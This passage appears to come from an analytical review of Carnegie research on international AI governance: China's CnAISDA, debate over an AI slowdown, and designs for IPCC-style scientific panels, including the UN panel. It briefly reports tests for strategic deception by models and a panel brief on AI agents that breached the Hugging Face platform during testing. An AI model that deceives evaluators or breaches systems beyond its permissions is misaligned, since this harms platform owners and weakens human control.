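Singer and colleagues base their main argument on this history. China set up CnAISDA without being required to by the kind of treaty that many people who work on AI policy hope for. Chinese experts met an idea abroad, saw that it suited them and adapted it to their own political system. Singer and colleagues think that ideas adopted this way may last longer than a rigid international framework whose members want different things. They advise foreign governments to focus less on formal structures and more on creating conditions in which China can take up safety measures for its own reasons.

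The history partly supports this argument. China copied the institutes voluntarily, and the Chinese company commitments of December 2024 spread in much the same way. But formal diplomacy mattered more than the argument implies. Chinese officials encountered the idea at a summit to which the British government had invited them despite considerable controversy, and CnAISDA debuted at another summit.

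A more serious difficulty lies in the paper's own condition that ideas cross borders when they "complement rather than challenge national interests". China gives up almost nothing by having a body that attends conferences, but it would give up much more by accepting a rule that could delay a Chinese company's best model, especially if American companies did not have to follow it. Governments negotiate treaties largely to deal with that problem, by making each side's restraint depend on the other's. CnAISDA shows that the parts of an idea that require little sacrifice can spread without a treaty, but it leaves open how to secure agreement on the parts that require more.

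Singer and colleagues thought that Beijing supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and called the association "a passport to important conversations". DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) similarly explained that the institute network had left China out at the start, and that CnAISDA was China's attempt to be included. CnAISDA's lack of staff and English-only website fit this explanation. Yao and Xue may still be sincere, since a government can support worried scientists for its own reasons.

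### The test in Shanghai

The authors said the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 would test CnAISDA's influence in China. They would look at how seriously China's top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

The results, which they reported in AI Frontiers that October, were poor. Premier Li Qiang launched an action plan for global AI governance and supported the creation of a world AI cooperation organization, but the emphasis was on spreading AI around the world. They concluded that frontier safety was a secondary priority for China, both at home and abroad, and that CnAISDA had "so far taken little substantive action". The expanded company commitments came out under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek was absent from them. CnAISDA also held well-attended panels on topics such as how countries might verify an AI agreement, which were probably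 new to many in the audience.

The best news from Shanghai was that a CnAISDA member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, to publish a framework for managing frontier risks and the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangers that Chinese evaluators had rarely examined, such as strategic deception by a model, and the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Although the tests followed the laboratory's own framework, they came closer to British and American practice in both risks and methods. This is better evidence than CnAISDA itself that ideas can spread without a treaty. Singer and colleagues had predicted in June that CnAISDA's real effect would come through its members, although the laboratory might well have done this work without CnAISDA.

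At the next conference, in July 2026, Xi Jinping gave the keynote for the first time. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), observers from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis disagreed about how much the attention to safety meant. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. He thought foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because China was building a network of specialized organizations. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still mostly meant security and control of information. He found that companies treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules, and that losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities.

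The two accounts are compatible, because Triolo was mainly describing research institutions and Graylin was describing companies and regulators. Even Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically affected a regulator's decision. The laboratory also builds models itself, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models.

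CnAISDA's own event that year was a closed evening meeting on testing and standards. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, one of the hosts, reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) that more than seventy people attended, including members of delegations from the UK, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. Yao warned of misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion". The technical work he and others presented came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, so CnAISDA was still bringing people together more than doing its own research.

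One of Li's proposals did produce an institution, but it had little to do with frontier safety. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that twenty-nine countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that week. Its members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no major Western democracy, and Graylin describes it as an effort to bring infrastructure and skills to poorer countries. China remained outside the institute network, so if Beijing mainly wanted CnAISDA to help it join, that effort had not succeeded.

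By the paper's test, CnAISDA is mostly symbolic, although it has some value in giving foreign institutes someone to talk to. Its members do the substantive work by running and publishing tests, but nothing in this arrangement yet gives anyone the power to stop a model's release.

### China's reaction to a slowdown

Carnegie's later work on China gives slightly more reason for hope. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of new models. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, to preserve the American lead. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script".

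Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that this was not a rejection of slowing down as such. Officials objected overwhelmingly to what Amodei had written about China. Outside government, many people in technology and policy doubted his motives or thought the plan unworkable, much as American skeptics did. But some influential members of China's AI policy community told the authors that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and were interested in a slowdown as one response. (The article comes from Carnegie's Asia Program, not the technology program, although Sheehan and Singer jointly direct the China AI Initiative.)

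This is evidence that the people CnAISDA was meant to strengthen still have allies. It is weaker evidence that they have influence, because private interest in an idea may not lead to policy. The episode also fits the claim that ideas spread when they suit national interests. The idea of a safety institute reached China through a summit invitation, while Amodei's proposal came with a plan to hold Chinese companies back.

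*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the Chinese government has shifted between prioritizing control and growth since 2017, depending on how it sees the country's technological and economic position. The government could therefore tighten control again for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, so stricter rules would not prove that CnAISDA had succeeded.

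Four days after Amodei's essay, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wanted China to establish a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks swiftly. The Communist Party had adopted a similar goal more than two years earlier, in July 2024.

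## Proposals for a scientific panel and the role of the United Nations

Safety institutes test particular models, but governments also need a body to gather research on AI and explain what scientists agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. People at Carnegie have proposed such a body since before the first summit, but they have disagreed about how much control governments should have over it.

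### A panel designed partly by AI companies

Carnegie published the first of these plans five days before the Bletchley Park summit. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) called for a new organization to assess what AI can do, how quickly it is improving and what dangers it poses. The seven authors included Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Carnegie did not publish the proposal under the technology program's name.

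The authors set out seven design principles:

- **Global engagement:** experts from around the world take part.
- **Scientific leadership:** experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society write analyses free of commercial bias.
- **Focus:** the panel deals with safety and security and leaves other issues to other bodies.
- **Impartiality:** it protects companies' intellectual property, so that they are willing to share detailed information.
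- **Distance from politics:** it avoids "acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority".
- **Benchmarks:** it develops internationally recognized measures of progress in AI.
- **Independence:** it has stable funding.

At first, the panel would only gather facts. The hope was that, because it had no power over anyone, it would earn enough trust to influence governments.

Suleyman and Amodei were therefore helping to design a body that would assess their own products. Involving them was practical because companies like theirs hold much of the evidence about the most capable models. But the design suited companies in several ways. The panel could request information but not demand it, and company employees could serve on it. The proposal was meant to keep out commercial bias but had no rule on who was ineligible or what members had to disclose. It left the governance structure for later discussion,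 which may have been meant to include such rules.

The proposal drew on the IPCC but left out its most distinctive feature, government approval of its summaries. The report that Yoshua Bengio began after Bletchley Park resembled the proposal in that scientists controlled the text and had no regulatory role, but it had a mandate of only one year and no permanent organization behind it.

### Why one report would not be enough

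The program published its own proposal, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), in August 2024. The paper drew on a workshop that Carnegie and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had held in July. Its twenty-four authors did not necessarily agree with every point.

They called the interim version of Bengio's report the most significant step yet toward global understanding of the risks of advanced AI. They also listed its limitations. It covered only risks, and only those of general-purpose AI, which left out systems such as facial recognition. (Ireland's representative recorded a concern that its tone was "excessively negative".) Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK alone had set the procedures. The report's writers had no way to use confidential company data.

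Pouget and colleagues did not think that a better-designed version could fix all of this at once, because the remedies conflict:

- A narrow report frustrates countries that care more about sharing in AI's benefits, including China and France. A broad one takes longer, gives governments more to argue about, and may worry countries that want a focus on danger.
- Peer review makes findings more reliable, but AI research moves so fast that much of the best work appears outside journals. The newest data often belongs to companies, which have reasons to be selective about what they share.
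- Governments are more likely to accept a text that they helped write. But they may also delay it or water it down, especially when the evidence is uncertain.

Their solution was two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would produce a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year.

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick had made a similar argument about AI governance as a whole that March in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from a different Carnegie program. They expected many overlapping institutions to govern AI because a single world body was unlikely. Pouget and colleagues applied similar reasoning to one task and were more specific about which body should do what.

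### A UN report written with governments

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to do what it does best, which is to bring governments together. Officials who had argued over a text for years would know the subject and one another, and many would go on to work on AI policy at home. The authors compared three existing bodies:

| Body | What governments do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | 195 countries approve the summary for policymakers line by line | A report takes five to seven years, and the process has become more politicized |
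| IPBES (biodiversity) | Help decide what a report covers and approve its summary, usually in less detail | Greater flexibility has made its work less consistent and less relevant to policy |
| UNSCEAR (atomic radiation) | Supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but do not approve them | Works for a stable field, with only thirty-one countries on its committee |

They thought the IPCC model would suit AI better than UNSCEAR's, because AI changes quickly and involves major economic and security interests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists their advice to cover benefits as well as risks and to involve policymakers as the IPCC does.

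The paper acknowledged that the model it recommended might be too ambitious, because no later body has matched the IPCC's influence and intergovernmental institutions have become more gridlocked. AI would also change several times before governments finished a single report. The recommendation makes sense only if the second, faster report also exists.

### Who could host the independent report

The second report needed a permanent host to provide staff and money while independent academics controlled the text. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates on four criteria. "Robust" means that political and commercial disputes would not distort the work.

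| Candidate | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had technical experts and close contact with AI companies, but they were young, varied in size and purpose, and depended on government money. The paper rated the network "strong" for robustness because it was a small group of friendly countries doing technical work. That rating now looks too high, given the later upheaval at the network's American member. The paper rated the network's inclusiveness "weak" because most countries, including China, were outside it.

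The OECD, a group of thirty-eight mostly wealthy countries, publishes expert reports every year and already worked on AI. But it generally needs its members' consensus, and China was unlikely to join the work as an equal partner.

The International Science Council brings together scientific organizations from around the world. Its nongovernmental status and wide membership earned it two "strong" ratings, more than either rival. It was still passed over because it often raises money project by project, had only recently expanded its work on AI, and might have less influence with companies than a government body would.

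They called the ratings initial indications and asked for more detailed analysis. They also advised against making the UN the host, because it lacked the UK institute's technical depth and running both reports could compromise the independent one. But they thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option if only one process were possible.

### Links between the reports and data from companies

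Under the plan, the UN could sign an agreement formally requesting the yearly report as a source for its own report. The two organizations could also observe each other's meetings, hold joint events and share some experts. The paper warned against closer ties because waiting for the UN would slow the yearly report, and pressure to make the findings match would threaten its independence. According to the paper, the UN also needed other sources, or some governments might reject its conclusions as the work of outsiders.

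A good report can be influential even if no formal arrangement requires the UN to draw on it. For example, the UN later drew on the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government.

Under the plan, trusted intermediaries would collect company data, including test results, usage statistics and evidence of harm, and remove sensitive details before passing it on. Safety institutes might do this. Governments could encourage honest disclosure by requiring reports or by giving companies some legal protection for what they share. This was the least developed part of the plan. One workshop participant said that companies were interested, but that is weak evidence that they would hand over damaging results.

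### The panel that the UN created

The UN General Assembly established its panel in August 2025. IISD, a sustainable development institute, traces the idea to the UN advisory body that Cuéllar had mentioned after Bletchley Park. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for forty experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel writes one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, and shorter briefs as needed. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

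Governments do not approve the panel's text. The resolution includes no approval step, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September 2026 press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The General Assembly can question the panel's co-chairs up to twice a year, but it cannot edit what they publish.

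The UN followed the advice of Pouget and colleagues on breadth but rejected their central recommendation. The panel most resembles UNSCEAR, the model they liked least. Governments have even less influence over the panel than over UNSCEAR, because the resolution does not let them commission reports or review drafts.

The negotiations help explain this outcome. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he says his bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. This supports Pouget and colleagues' view of political acceptance, because the countries most often left out of AI governance were the ones asking for a role.

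*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had offered a compromise, with a council of forty countries above a committee of fifteen to twenty experts. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any country could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. Robert Trager had also been a core contributor to the 2024 paper.

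This would have prevented any single government from blocking the report, so a yearly schedule might have been realistic. But twenty-seven countries could have rewritten a scientific finding they disliked. The design would have been safer if it had allowed only footnotes, because these would have shown readers which governments objected to a passage without letting politicians replace the scientists' words.

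Morse and colleagues also wanted to exclude people with direct ties to industry or government from the expert committee, but would have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The UN requires its panelists to disclose conflicts of interest but does not ban such ties. Four of the forty panelists work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke.

Governments have their own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Under the resolution, its two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, so delegates do not have to negotiate a common text. In UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador called it the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. Much of its agenda concerns poorer countries' access to AI, which Csernatoni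 wanted the UN to take on.

The panel's scientists write separately from the Dialogue, where governments talk. This protects the science, since governments cannot change the panel's findings, but officials miss the experience of working through the evidence line by line, which Pouget and colleagues valued almost as much as the report itself. The next Dialogue will be harder because its co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on priorities. During a review in its session beginning in September 2027, the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel.

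### The panel's first year

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report's central warning, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards are failing to keep up with AI's capabilities. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) highlighted a finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months.

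In September the panel published its first brief, about AI agents that had breached the Hugging Face platform that summer while OpenAI was testing them. The panel concluded that stopping those agents did not show that people could reliably control more capable ones. It refused to treat this uncertainty as reassuring, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

Pouget and colleagues expected a UN process to be too slow for this kind of work. They also warned that if scientists led it, the UN might dilute the treatment of risk and still not win political acceptance. The panel has worked quickly, largely because it does not need governments' approval, and the UN has not diluted its treatment of risk. In fact, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel gives catastrophic risk more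 attention than the everyday harms of existing systems and has not explained why.

The panel's political acceptance is less certain. The United States has rejected global control of AI twice this year, in Delhi and at the UN. American officials might have found it harder to ignore a report they had helped write, but they might also have refused to take part or blocked the report.

Tucker and colleagues also question the panel's independence. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund support it financially, but the report does not give the amounts or conditions. The panel warns that developers often assess their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. And forty experts from different fields must disagree about a great deal, but the report mostly presents a consensus. (Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating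 the panel.)

These are reasonable criticisms, and the panel could answer most of them by publishing more about its methods, funding and members. The lack of independent evidence is harder to fix because the resolution gives the panel no access to confidential company data and creates no intermediary to obtain it.

Four days after the September brief came out, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's allegation, and ties to a company's funders do not prove bias. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' interests before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including having members step aside from some decisions. This process offers more protection than the 2023 proposal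 did, but outsiders cannot check how well it works while the individual declarations remain unpublished.

### The yearly report without a permanent home

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) continued the independent report, publishing the second full International AI Safety Report in February 2026, a year after the first. They narrowed it to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", partly to complement the UN panel. The writers had full discretion over the text. The division of labor between the independent report and the UN panel is close to what Pouget and colleagues had proposed.

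None of their three candidates became the host. The British government commissioned the second report too, and the UK AI Security Institute shared the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. Pouget and colleagues had suggested keeping the British arrangement only until a permanent one was ready, but nobody has replaced it.

The arrangement also falls short of their minimum for global inclusiveness, which is the participation of the countries most involved in developing advanced AI. The report lists more than thirty countries and international organizations that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States. Several Americans contributed as individuals, including Singer, one of the writers, so the program has a stake in the report's success.

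The yearly report's main link with the UN panel is Bengio, who chaired the report and was elected co-chair of the panel in March 2026, alongside the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the two projects share experts, and a common leader makes it easier to avoid duplication. But it also makes agreement between their reports less informative, because the same person helped shape both.

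Bengio's last documented term as chair of the yearly report ended on 31 March 2026. As of November, Kahl had found no record of a renewal. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027.
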